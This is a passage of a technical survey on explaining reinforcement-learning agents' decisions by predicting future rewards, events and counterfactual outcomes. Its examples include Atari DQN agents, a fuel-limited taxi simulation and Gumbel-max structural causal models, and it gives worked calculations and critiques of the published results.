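Towers and colleagues tested their method on three Atari games, starting from publicly available DQN agents. For each game, they trained a new network with QDagger, a procedure in which a new agent learns from an existing one, called the teacher. The new agent first trained on the teacher's stored experience for a million steps, then played for four million more. An extra term in the training objective kept its choices close to the teacher's.

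They tried between 5 and 25 separate outputs, and found no loss of performance from using more. With 25 outputs, the final scores in one training run were slightly higher than the original agents':

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores show that an agent can make the additional predictions and still play well, but not that the predictions improved its play. The retrained agents also had more training, and a single run is weak evidence for such small differences. Towers and colleagues used agents with 40 outputs for their published explanations because smaller numbers of outputs had worked so well.

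Training ran at 248 steps per second, about 10% slower than the 274 of an ordinary DQN. The larger output accounts for only part of the slowdown, since QDagger also has to run the teacher's network.

Mark Towers expected more problems, because every output is trained on other outputs and errors could spread among them. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) suggests that training on the teacher's experience kept the outputs stable. If so, training such a network from scratch may be harder.

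### What the predictions look like

DQN agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. In these games every reward then becomes 0 or 1, so the expected reward at a step, before discounting, is the probability of scoring on that step. In one Space Invaders state, the agent with 40 outputs predicted rewards every eight or nine steps, which matches how often it can shoot an alien. The first two peaks, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, were sharp. The third was spread over two steps, and the fourth over roughly ten.

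A low, wide peak can appear even when the agent is nearly certain to shoot the alien, if the exact timing is uncertain. Adding up the undiscounted predictions across the peak gives the expected number of rewards in that period. A sum of 1 could mean one certain reward or an even chance of two rewards or none.

Towers notes that the predictions can also be noisy around zero because the networks did not train for very long. In one Breakout example, the network predicted a reward of 1.03, which is too high to be a probability. The tests with the original agents compared scores and total action values, so they don't confirm that the reward predicted for a particular step is right.

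Separate outputs also let researchers examine which parts of the screen affect near and distant rewards. In one Breakout state, a saliency map for the next step highlighted the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. That seems sensible, but in a state near the end of the game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

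People without technical training may struggle with these charts, so Towers also had a language model summarise the predictions. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out from the chart and summary which of four goals an agent was pursuing. Participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from the only goal with negative rewards, which people could recognise from the sign alone. The test used predictions for one action, so it doesn't show how well people understand a comparison of two.

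### Firing now or later in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine and scores by shooting targets. Towers and colleagues compared firing with doing nothing for one step. Subtracting the expected rewards for doing nothing from those for firing gives a positive peak followed by a negative one, after which the expected rewards for the two actions converge. If the agent doesn't fire now, it will probably fire a moment later and earn the same reward then.

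The caption in the 2024 paper mistakenly describes the actions as left and right. The charts are labelled "noop" (no operation) and "fire", and Towers corrected the caption in his thesis. The caption for a similar chart of River Raid, another Atari game, still mentions left and right, although the charts are labelled "noop" and "fire". An explanation should name both actions on the chart and state which one is subtracted from the other, since reversing the order turns every gain into a loss.

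A short delay reduces the return only slightly. With the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, receiving 1 point in 14 steps instead of 10 lowers the return by about 0.04. That is about the same as the average action gap of the Double DQN agent mentioned earlier, which also played Seaquest. Delays like this may be one reason why the gaps in such games are so small.

### How to read a curve of differences

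Three invented examples show the main patterns. The discount factor is 0.9, and in each example the chosen action earns 1 point on step 2:

| Pattern | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Everything later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 | +0.90 | 0 | −0.73 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Lasting gain | 0 | +0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Loss beyond the horizon | 0 | +0.90 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.60 |

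In the first row, the alternative earns the same point two steps later, so the chosen action only saves time. In the second, the alternative never earns that point. In the third, the chosen action also gains a point, but it leads to a larger loss after the fourth step and is worse overall.

A delay is easiest to recognise without discounting, because the positive and negative peaks then cancel exactly. A running total of the undiscounted differences rises and returns to zero after a delay, but stays above zero after a lasting gain. The running total also helps when the timing is uncertain, since a sharp early peak and a wide later one can be hard to compare by eye. The discounted differences are still needed to show how much each step contributes to the preference.

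Small isolated peaks are as suspect as small differences between reward types. With 41 entries on the chart, about two of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance.

The most serious mistake is to leave out the remainder. Without the "everything later" column, the last two rows of the table are identical, although their recommended actions are opposite. Even with the remainder, the chart doesn't show whether the loss comes just after the horizon or much later.

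The size of the possible omission is easy to calculate. If each reward lies between r_min and r_max, the difference beyond N steps can be as large as:

γᴺ(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

For the Atari agents, with 40 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this is about 67 points out of a possible 100, so two-thirds of the total discounted weight lies beyond the chart. The Seaquest curves therefore show that the two actions lead to similar rewards by the end of the 40 steps, but they don't rule out a later difference. Reducing the weight beyond the chart to 10% would take about 230 steps, which 40 outputs could cover if each represented six steps.

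## Tracing the events and the strategy that follow each action

The expected rewards at each step are the same in both towns, but the taxi can run out of fuel only in the first. To tell the towns apart, the operator needs to know which events are likely to follow each action, and when.

### One value, two futures

Yau and colleagues use a small example to show why action values can't supply this information. An agent starts at a junction and moves to either an upper or a lower node. At each node, one action ends the run with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1. Without discounting, both first moves are worth 2, so the agent may settle on either route. Someone who knows only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent will take.

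Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can recover the future behind a value. Their example supports only the narrower conclusion that the future can't be recovered from the values alone. One can still run the trained policy and watch where it goes.

Running the policy shows what will happen, but Yau and colleagues wanted to know which future the agent's learned values are based on. The two futures can differ if the agent learned from unrepresentative experience.

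### Counting expected visits

Their solution is to learn a belief map alongside the action values. The map H(s,a) is a table with an entry for every state-action pair x. The entry for x is the expected discounted number of visits to x after the agent takes action a in state s, where a visit h steps later counts as γʰ.

Whenever the agent updates an action value, it also moves the map a fraction of the way towards this target:

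1ₛₐ + γH(s′,b)

Here 1ₛₐ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and b is the action with the highest value in the next state s′. The action value moves the same fraction of the way towards r + γQ(s′,b). The two rules are identical except that one counts a visit and the other counts a reward. Multiplying every expected visit by its reward therefore gives the action value:

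Q(s,a) = Σₓ H(s,a)[x] R(x)

The proof is by induction. The equation is true at the start if the map and the action values are all initialized to zero. Each update changes both sides by the same amount, so the equation remains true throughout training, even while the values are still wrong. The proof requires tables with an entry for every state and action, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

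For the taxi, the visits can be grouped by what happens:

| Expected discounted visits | First town: passenger | First town: station | Second town: nearby passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (−1 each) | 1.90 | 3.44 | 1.90 |
| Delivery (20, 20 and 16) | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| Running dry (−20) | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Action value | 11.06 | 9.68 | 11.06 |

The two chosen trips have the same value but different maps. But the map still mixes probability with delay, so an entry of 0.081 could mean a 10% chance of running dry on the third step or an 8.1% chance of running dry immediately.

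Counting future visits is an older idea. Khan and colleagues used it to explain course advice, and works such as *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (2016) call it the successor representation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that the same visit counts can be used with any reward function, which is useful when rewards change. In its example of an agent moving randomly through a maze, the entry is 5.97 for a nearby cell and 0.16 for a more distant one. Entries can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. Yau and colleagues instead wanted a map that matches the values the agent has learned, including any mistakes in them.

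### A blackjack agent with too little experience

In blackjack, a player who "hits" draws another card and loses if the total goes over 21. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. They compared each agent's belief map with simulated play for a hand worth 7 against a dealer showing 5.

The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust after a hit than the simulation did, and the agent stopped drawing cards too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the extra busts must come from later draws.

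Simulation alone would have shown that the agent played cautiously. The belief map also showed why, which suggests giving the agent more varied experience rather than changing its reward.

A belief map can disagree with simulation even when nothing is wrong. Yau and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, dividing the cart's possible positions and speeds into 162 cells. Repeating a simulation from the same exact position always produced the same run, but the belief map was much more spread out. They attribute the spread to the coarse cells, each of which covers many exact positions with different futures.

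### Comparing two maps

Subtracting the alternative action's map from the chosen action's map shows which states become more or less frequent. Multiplying these differences by the rewards gives the difference in return.

Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the two best actions in a standard taxi simulation. In one state, the actions led to two different routes that were equally good. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place. They scaled the maps to lie between 0 and 1 for these comparisons, so recovering the return difference requires the unscaled maps.

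When Chen and colleagues apply their comparison with the average future to events, those that an action makes more likely get positive values and those it makes less likely get negative ones. The values sum to zero because every future has the same total discounted weight when the steps after a run ends are counted.

When two actions are compared directly, the differences should also add up to zero. If they don't, something is missing from the table. For example, over five steps in the first town, choosing the passenger instead of the station changes driving by −1.54, delivery by +0.07, running dry by +0.08 and "already finished" by +1.39.

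Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the differences without a simulator that can restore its state. A classifier predicts which first action led to a later event. Suppose people try both trips equally often, and the classifier attributes 90% of empty tanks to the direct trip. Empty tanks are then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as frequent after the direct trip as on average. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues tested only the version that restores the simulator's state.

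The main drawback of belief maps is their size. For the cart and pole, the network that predicted the map had 648 outputs, while the network for action values had two. Neural networks also start from random weights rather than zero, so the proof no longer applies. Yau and colleagues found the resulting comparisons fuzzier.

They suggest counting visits to a few meaningful concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. Saulières describes a related method by Tsuchiya and colleagues, which learns a separate action value for each user-defined type of state.

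### The probability of an event at each step

Ruggeri and colleagues also replace individual states with a few named quantities, and they predict each quantity separately for every future step. They call their method Temporal Policy Decomposition. Its basic unit is the expected future outcome:

O_h(s,a) = E[o(s_h, a_h, s_h₊₁)]

The function o measures the chosen quantity during one transition, and h is the number of steps after the first action. The compared action causes the transition at h = 0, and the policy chooses every later action. h = 0 corresponds to step 1 in the previous section's tables.

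If the quantity is the reward, this gives the same kind of list as Temporal Reward Decomposition. If it is an event, such as refuelling, o is an indicator function, which equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so its expected value is the probability of the event. For the direct trip in the first town, the probabilities at h = 2 are 0.9 for delivery and 0.1 for running out of fuel.

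The expected reward can be rebuilt from these probabilities under two conditions. Exactly one of the named events must happen at each step, and each event must always bring the same reward. With r_k for the reward of event k and E_h,k for its probability at step h:

R_h = Σ_k r_k E_h,k

Q(s,a) = Σ_h γʰR_h

At h = 2, the expected reward is 16 in both towns, but delivery is certain only in the second. The operator can see this from the event probabilities but not from the return difference.

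Adding up an event's probability at each time step gives the expected number of times it happens within the horizon. If the event can happen only once, as with running dry, the sum is the probability that it happens within the horizon.

The probabilities don't show which events happen in the same run. Suppose half of a taxi's runs include refuelling and half end with an empty tank. The runs that include refuelling might be the ones that arrive safely, or the ones that fail because the station is too far away. The predicted probabilities could be identical in both cases. Sampled trajectories would show the difference. Another solution is to add a "has refuelled" marker to the state and define "runs dry after refuelling" as a separate event.

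### Learning from exploratory data

As with a critic, learning what follows an action the policy avoids requires exploratory data. But an agent that explores usually keeps exploring on later steps, so a record of what happened ten steps later would reflect that exploration instead of how the policy being explained would continue.

Ruggeri and colleagues solve this with fixed-horizon learning, a method that De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed for a different purpose. Let F_n(s,a) be the expected discounted total of an outcome over the first n steps. Its training target is:

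o + γF_n₋₁(s′,b)

Here b is the action the policy being explained would choose next, even if the exploring program took a different one. F₀ is always 0. F₁ is trained to predict the average immediate outcome, F₂ is trained using F₁, and so on.

Because no total is updated from its own estimate, errors can't feed back on themselves. Ordinary one-step learning can diverge when it combines exploratory data with approximate values. De Asis and colleagues tested their method on a seven-state problem designed to cause this divergence. Predictions up to 100 steps ahead showed some instability at the start but consistently converged over 1,000 runs.

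Each single step can then be recovered by subtraction:

O_h = (F_h₊₁ − F_h) / γʰ

For delivery on the taxi's direct trip, F₂ is 0 and F₃ is 0.729, so O₂ is 0.729/0.81 = 0.9. The numbering is easy to get wrong because, in Ruggeri and colleagues' paper, a total with index h covers h steps in the definition but h + 1 in the subtraction formula. An implementation should check that its first total contains exactly one outcome.

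When De Asis and colleagues use their method to choose actions, they pick the best next action separately for each horizon. Subtracting one horizon's total from another's would therefore mix different policies, just as HRA mixes policies across reward types.

Learning takes more computation as the number of steps grows. De Asis and colleagues reduce this by learning in blocks of n steps, which takes n − 1 + H/n operations per update for a horizon of H. With a horizon of 100 and blocks of ten, that is 19 operations instead of 100. The blocks have the same drawbacks as the grouped time steps in Temporal Reward Decomposition.

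Ruggeri and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in tables, every total converges to its correct value under the same conditions that make drQ's parts converge, which include shrinking learning rates. They prove this one horizon at a time, from shortest to longest, because each total has a stable target once the total for the next shorter horizon has converged.

Their experiment used a constant learning rate of 0.1, so this guarantee doesn't apply. At that rate, an estimate depends mainly on the last 20 or so visits. If a move has a 10% chance of meeting traffic, the estimate of that chance fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.07, however long training lasts.

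### Why distant events are harder to predict

Dividing by γʰ can magnify errors. If F₂₉ and F₃₀ are each wrong by up to 0.01, their difference can be wrong by 0.02. The resulting error in O₂₉ depends on the discount factor used in training:

| Discount factor | γ²⁹ | Largest error in O₂₉ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.747 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.047 | 0.42 |

A probability that is off by 0.42 is useless. Ruggeri and colleagues avoided this error by training their predictions with a discount factor of 1, even though the policy's was 0.99. This works because an event's probability doesn't depend on the discount factor. They need the policy's discount factor only later, to rebuild the return.

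It is also possible to skip the subtraction, because the probability of an event h steps from now is the average probability, over the possible next states, that it will happen h − 1 steps from then:

O_h(s,a) = E[O_h₋₁(s′,b)]

Ruggeri and colleagues say that expected outcomes can't be learned directly from exploratory data, but this rule learns them that way, and Towers and colleagues train their separate rewards in much the same way. With tables, the two approaches give identical estimates if they start at zero and learn from the same transitions at the same rate, because the errors in neighbouring totals then cancel. The magnified errors are mainly a risk for neural networks and for totals trained separately.

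Both approaches pass information back one step at a time, so predictions for distant events take longer to learn. Suppose a taxi always drives through the same ten states and delivers its passenger on the tenth step. All estimates start at zero and move a tenth of the way towards their targets on each run. After 50 runs, the estimated probability of delivery is over 0.99 in the last state but only 0.02 in the first. After 200 runs, it is over 0.99 in the first state too. Ruggeri and colleagues saw the same pattern in their results, where most errors were underestimates.

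The explanation also can cover only a limited number of steps. By the bound in the previous section, a horizon of 30 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 can leave out up to 74% of the largest possible difference. Reducing that to 1% would take 459 steps.

The bound is far too pessimistic when most runs end within the horizon, since nothing happens after a run has ended, so it helps to report the probability that the run is still going at the last step. However, Ruggeri and colleagues calculate the probability that a run has ended by subtracting the other events' probabilities from 1. If those are underestimated, too many runs appear to have ended and the horizon looks more adequate than it is, which is why they label this category "terminated/unknown".

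### Ten units of fuel or nine

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of the standard taxi simulation. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and on one move in ten the taxi gets stuck in traffic, using the fuel without moving. Refuelling adds two units, up to a maximum of 20. The taxi earns 10 for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off. It loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel.

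Training a near-optimal policy took 500,000 steps. Training predictions for six events (pickup, dropoff, refuelling, running out of fuel, traffic and ordinary moves) over a horizon of 30 steps then took five million steps for each event, ten times as many as the policy.

One pair of explanations covers two states that differ only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel between steps 4 and 12, and pickups start only around step 18. The policy has evidently learned that the taxi needs at least 10 units to attempt the trip.

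The predictions also show a backup plan. Even with 10 units, the taxi has some chance of refuelling, because it heads for the station if it meets traffic early.

With 10 units of fuel, there is an expected loss at step 10 from runs in which traffic uses up the fuel. With 9 units, the risk is smaller and comes much later, but the taxi is penalized for many more moves. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who dislikes the gamble with 10 units could adjust the penalty for running out of fuel until the policy refuels in that case too. With 9 units, dropoffs continue through step 29, the chart's last step, so the horizon may cut off some later deliveries.

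### Moving south or east

The other example compares two actions in the same state. If the taxi moves south, as the policy chooses, it will most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and drop them off at step 7. The plan doesn't include refueling, and the taxi has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. This is close to the probability of meeting traffic on at least one of the trip's six moves, 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, which suggests that the taxi has just enough fuel to get there without any delay.

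If the taxi moves east instead, it no longer has enough fuel for the direct trip, so it heads for the station. This one move changes the whole strategy, even though the taxi follows the same policy afterwards.

The difference in expected rewards favours south from step 2 onwards, when the pickup is likely. The difference is large at step 5, because a taxi that went east may run out of fuel then. This large advantage disappears at step 6, when the taxi that went south faces a similar risk. By step 29, south is clearly better, and the remaining difference comes mainly from the longer route and refuelling.

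The final difference shows that moving south saves time and fuel, but it hides the roughly even chance that the taxi will run out of fuel whichever way it goes, because subtraction cancels a risk that both actions share. An explanation should therefore show the event probabilities for each action as well as the difference. Here, an operator could see from those probabilities that the important question is how the taxi came to have so little fuel.

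### How accurate the predictions were

The simulation is small enough for dynamic programming to calculate the true probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predictions with these probabilities in every state that the policy visited during 10,000 episodes. The table shows the root mean squared error and the largest error, based on ten repetitions.

| Event | Typical error, unchosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, unchosen actions |
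|---|---|---|---|
| Dropoff | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary move | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

They conclude that the predictions are accurate for all actions and that the explanations are trustworthy. The typical errors support this conclusion, but the largest ones don't. An error of 0.78 means the prediction for an ordinary move at some step was almost completely wrong. An error of 0.34 in the probability of running out of fuel changes the expected reward at that step by 34 points, more than the reward for a successful trip.

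The typical errors are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because most events have a probability of zero at most steps, and those steps are easy to get right. If an action led to a 2% chance of running out of fuel at only one of the 30 steps, a predictor that always predicted zero would miss the only risk but still have a mean squared error of just 0.02²/30, or about 0.000013. The measured figure for unchosen actions was 0.000007. It would help to report errors separately for the steps where an event has a real chance of happening.

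The largest errors are the worst cases among many states and steps, so most explanations will be far more accurate. But people tend to ask about unusual decisions, and the largest errors were usually for actions the policy didn't choose, which a comparison depends on. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that future work add confidence intervals to the predictions.

### The failure probability that reverses a choice

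Event probabilities also show how much error a comparison can tolerate. Here is an invented decision with the same rewards and no discounting. A taxi can take a direct route with 6 moves and a 20% chance of running out of fuel. Or it can take a route with 20 moves and refuelling steps and a 2% chance of running out. Each move or refuelling step costs 1. Any failure happens at the end of the route, after the pickup. The expected returns are:

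Direct: 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 6 = 0

Refuelling: 10 + 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 − 20 = 7.6

The taxi chooses to refuel, and the return difference of 7.6 splits up as follows:

| Event | Refuelling | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Dropoff | +19.6 | +16 | +3.6 |
| Running out of fuel | −2 | −20 | +18 |
| Moves and refuelling | −20 | −6 | −14 |
| Total | +7.6 | 0 | +7.6 |

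The taxi takes 14 extra steps mainly to avoid the risk of running out of fuel. The pickup does not affect the decision because it happens on both routes.

If p is the direct route's chance of failure, its expected return is:

10 + 20(1 − p) − 100p − 6 = 24 − 120p

This equals 7.6 when p is about 0.137, and the direct route is better when p is lower. The operator can compare this threshold with what they know about local traffic, which is much easier than judging whether 7.6 is large.

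The true probability of 0.2 is only 0.063 above the threshold. A typical error from the taxi experiment, 0.003, would not change the choice, but the largest error for an unchosen action, 0.34, could reverse it. Simulating the direct route about 160 times would give an estimate of p with a standard error of roughly 0.032, half the distance to the threshold.

The choice of route also depends on the penalty for running out of fuel. With a penalty of P, the direct route has an expected return of 20 − 0.2P and the refuelling route has one of 9.6 − 0.02P, so they tie when P is about 58. If the designer had set the penalty at 50, the direct route would have had the higher expected return, though its chance of running out of fuel would still have been 20%.

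## Simulating both futures, with fresh or identical chance

A recorded run shows which events happen together and in what order, which event probabilities do not. Anyone with a simulator that can restore its state can record a run after each action and compare the two runs.

### Running both futures

The procedure starts like the rollouts that estimate a return difference, but it keeps the whole recording instead of just the return:

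1. From the same saved state, force each action in turn and let the continuation policy act until k steps have passed. Record every state, event and reward.
2. Line up the two recordings. Find where they first differ, whether they meet again, and what happens in only one of them.
3. Repeat with new random numbers and count how often each kind of difference occurs.

You can match the recordings by step number or by event. Suppose the taxi refuels on the second step of its trip through the station. Matching by step number makes the two trips differ from start to finish. If you match by event, both usually end in a delivery, and the trip through the station adds a refuelling stop and a two-step delay. This second description is easier to use here, but step numbers work better when timing matters, as with two cars approaching the same junction.

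In the first town, where the risk of an empty tank is one in ten, a single pair of runs usually wouldn't show an empty tank, and even ten pairs would show none 35% of the time. An explanation that shows one pair of runs should therefore also include the outcome frequencies from many pairs.

### Named consequences

A recorded run is a long list of numbers that most people can't read, so the method of van der Waa and colleagues translates it into conditions and outcomes. In their example, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster that moves towards the agent. Classifiers turn each state into conditions that the designer has named, such as "next to a forest". Another function predicts the outcome of each action, such as "in a trap", and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad.

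A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns this suggestion into a policy by adding a bonus Q_I to the agent's own action values:

Q_f(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)

The bonus applies to the actions the user suggested and is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the starting state. With σ = 2, it has 37% of its strength at a distance of 2 and almost none at 6, where the agent follows the original policy again. The printed formula for the bonus needs correcting because it uses the suggested action's immediate reward minus the original action's, which is negative whenever the suggested action has the lower immediate reward. To make the agent follow the suggestion, the bonus has to exceed the gap between the two action values.

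The method then simulates both policies, translates both paths into consequences and keeps those that appear on only one path. Suppose the agent's path includes the forest and the goal, while the suggested path includes the forest, the wall and the monster. The explanation would be that the agent's path reaches the goal and the suggested one meets the wall and the monster. It omits the forest because both paths include it. It would do so even if one path crossed one forest tile and the other crossed ten, because sets don't record how often something happens.

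A more serious weakness is that the method shows only one path for each policy. When a move can have several outcomes, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable one each time, so the explanation would leave out the taxi's risk of an empty tank.

The path can also be very unlikely. If each of 30 moves has a 90% chance of going as intended, all 30 do so only 4% of the time. The path may not even be the most likely one. Suppose a move leads to state X with probability 0.6 and to state Y with probability 0.4. From X there are four equally likely next states, and from Y there is only one. Following the most likely transition at each step gives a path through X with probability 0.15, while the path through Y has probability 0.4. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the option of building a Markov chain instead, which would keep every path and its probability, but sampling many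 runs and counting the named consequences is simpler.

### Two cars on one screen

COViz, a tool built by Amitai and colleagues, shows people two futures side by side. Its test environment is a simulated highway where the agent's car can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. At every state in a run, the program finds the policy's best and second-best actions. It takes the second-best action, lets the policy continue until it has recorded k = 7 states, then reloads the original state and continues with the best action. A run of 80 steps therefore needs 560 extra simulated steps. The viewer sees the real car and a red rectangle that marks where the car would have been after the second-best action.

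They chose the number of steps, k, to suit the highway. If k is too small, the two futures have no time to diverge, and if it is too large, later decisions affect what the viewer sees more than the decision in question does. A summary for users contains the four pairs of futures whose final states differ most in value, and any two of its recordings may share at most five states.

In the study, COViz collected 200 simulations, each a separate drive, and recorded only one alternative future for each state along the way. If another car brakes in only one of the two futures, the viewer may attribute a difference due to chance to the agent's action. The published pseudocode reloads the simulation but doesn't specify whether it also resets the random-number generator. Resetting it would produce the same traffic in both futures, as long as the random draws stay aligned.

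Watching the two cars also doesn't show how the agent weighs what happens to them, so Amitai and colleagues combine the recordings with bars that split each action's value by reward type.

### Causal chains and nearby dangers

A video shows what follows an action, but not which event caused which. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, start with a causal graph that a person has drawn. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is labeled with the action that makes one variable affect another. During training, the method fits an equation to each arrow's data. To explain an action, it follows the arrows from that action to the rewards and reports the first and last links. To explain why the agent did not take another action, it compares the chosen action's chain with the other action's chain and reports the differences.

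In an example from the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent builds supply depots instead of barracks. The explanation is that more depots serve the agent's goal of destroying more units and buildings. Barracks serve the same goal, so the goal can't explain the preference. The choice depends on the number of depots. The agent has one, and the method calculates that it would need three before barracks became the better choice. This part of the answer describes an altered state, not the future that would follow from building barracks.

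The learned equations predicted the agent's next action 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but at most 56.9% of the time for a two-legged walker with continuous actions. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds chains in which one action makes a later one possible. Both methods need the causal structure beforehand. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) simulates the alternative action for a fixed number of steps in a learned model, then compares the causal chains of the two futures.

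Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two paths by what lies near them. They train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward c. Its training target is:

|r_c| + γ max_b U_c(s′,b)

When a user suggests another action, the system simulates both paths and averages each predictor along each one. A typical explanation is that going up leads through a region affected by dangerous obstacles, so going down seems safer.

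These averages are not probabilities. Because the target uses the absolute value of the reward and the highest next value, a predictor for a penalty describes an agent that is trying to reach the danger. With γ = 0.9, stairs that such an agent could fall down on its third step have an influence of 0.81, even if the real policy would never go near the edge. So the explanation shows that a path passes close to the stairs, but not that the robot would have fallen. Averaging also makes the same brief danger look smaller on a longer path.

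In a small grid world, choosing the action with the most positive and least negative influence matched the policy's choice 72% of the time. A classifier trained on the influence values matched it 76% of the time. In states where at least one influence was above 0.1, the simple rule matched it 83% of the time.

### What usually happens and what would have happened

Every simulation so far has estimated what tends to follow an action. After an accident, people usually want to know what would have happened on that particular occasion. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) illustrate the difference with two questions about driving in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. "If I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is about the effect of an action. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about an event that has already happened, so the answer has to take account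 of how it turned out.

The return difference is a forecast of what tends to happen. COViz's alternative paths are also forecasts of this kind unless both recordings share the same chance events, even though COViz calls them counterfactual.

Suppose the taxi went straight for the passenger and ran out of fuel. In the first town, going through the station always leads to a delivery, so the taxi would have delivered the passenger if it had refuelled first. But when both actions depend on luck, knowing their probabilities is not enough to determine what would have happened.

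Take two actions in a game. Action A wins with probability 0.6 and action B wins with probability 0.5. The game could use a ten-sided die in at least three ways:

| How the game works | If A lost, chance that B would have won | If B lost, chance that A would have won |
|---|---|---|
| One die: A wins on 1–6, B wins on 1–5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A separate die for each action | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One die: A wins on 1–6, B wins on 6–10 | 1 | 1 |

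In the first version, A loses when the die shows 7 to 10, and B would have lost on those rolls too. B loses on 6 to 10, and of those five numbers, A would have won only on 6. In the second version, the results of the two actions are independent. In the third, on every roll, at least one of the actions wins.

Someone who plays the game a million times can't tell which version it is, because each round reveals the result of only one action, and in every version A wins 60% of its rounds and B wins 50%. The difference in expected return is therefore the same. Suppose someone played B 100 times and lost 50. In the first version, switching to A would have turned 10 losses into wins. In the second, it would have turned 30 losses into wins and 20 wins into losses. The net gain is 10 in both, but the chance that A would have won a particular lost round is 20% in the first version and 60% in the second.

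### Structural causal models

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, deal with this problem by assuming a particular mechanism for luck. A structural causal model calculates each variable from its causes and a random number. For a decision process, the next state is:

s′ = f(s, a, U)

U stands for all the randomness in that step. To work out what would have happened under a different action, we find the values of U that are consistent with what did happen, change the action, and recalculate the result with those same values. The table's first row was calculated this way from a single die roll.

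The die works for two outcomes, but a step in a decision process can have many possible next states. Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max construction, which was already a common way to sample from a list of probabilities. For each possible next state i, draw a number u_i between 0 and 1 and calculate g_i = −log(−log u_i). The next state is the one with the highest score:

score_i = log p_i + g_i

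This picks each state with exactly the right probability. To find out what another action would have led to, we keep every g_i and use that action's probabilities instead.

Suppose action B lost with g_win = 0.2 and g_lose = 0.4. B's scores were −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 for winning and −0.69 + 0.4 = −0.29 for losing. With A's probabilities, the scores are −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 for winning and −0.92 + 0.4 = −0.52 for losing, so A would have won. In practice, nobody observes the g values, so the method draws many sets of them, keeps the sets that reproduce the observed result and averages over those. When the observed result is that B lost, A would have won in 20% of the kept sets. When it is that A lost, B would have lost in all of them. The first row of the table shows these results.

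Oberst and Sontag prefer this construction because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. An observed outcome i can change to another outcome j only if the new action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Switching from A to B multiplies the probability of losing by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and the probability of winning by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, so a loss under A would still be a loss under B.

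They show why such a rule is useful with an example that has four outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the chosen action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 happened. A simulator could give each outcome a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and pick the stretch that contains a random number. Outcome 2 then means the number was between 0.25 and 0.5, and with the alternative action the same number gives outcome 3. This is odd, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Counterfactual stability rules out outcome 3 in this case. If the simulator uses the order 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, the same number gives outcome 4.

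### How much to trust the answer

Counterfactual stability allows only one answer when there are two outcomes. For more than two, Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that had this property and worked for every set of probabilities, but they didn't prove that none exists.

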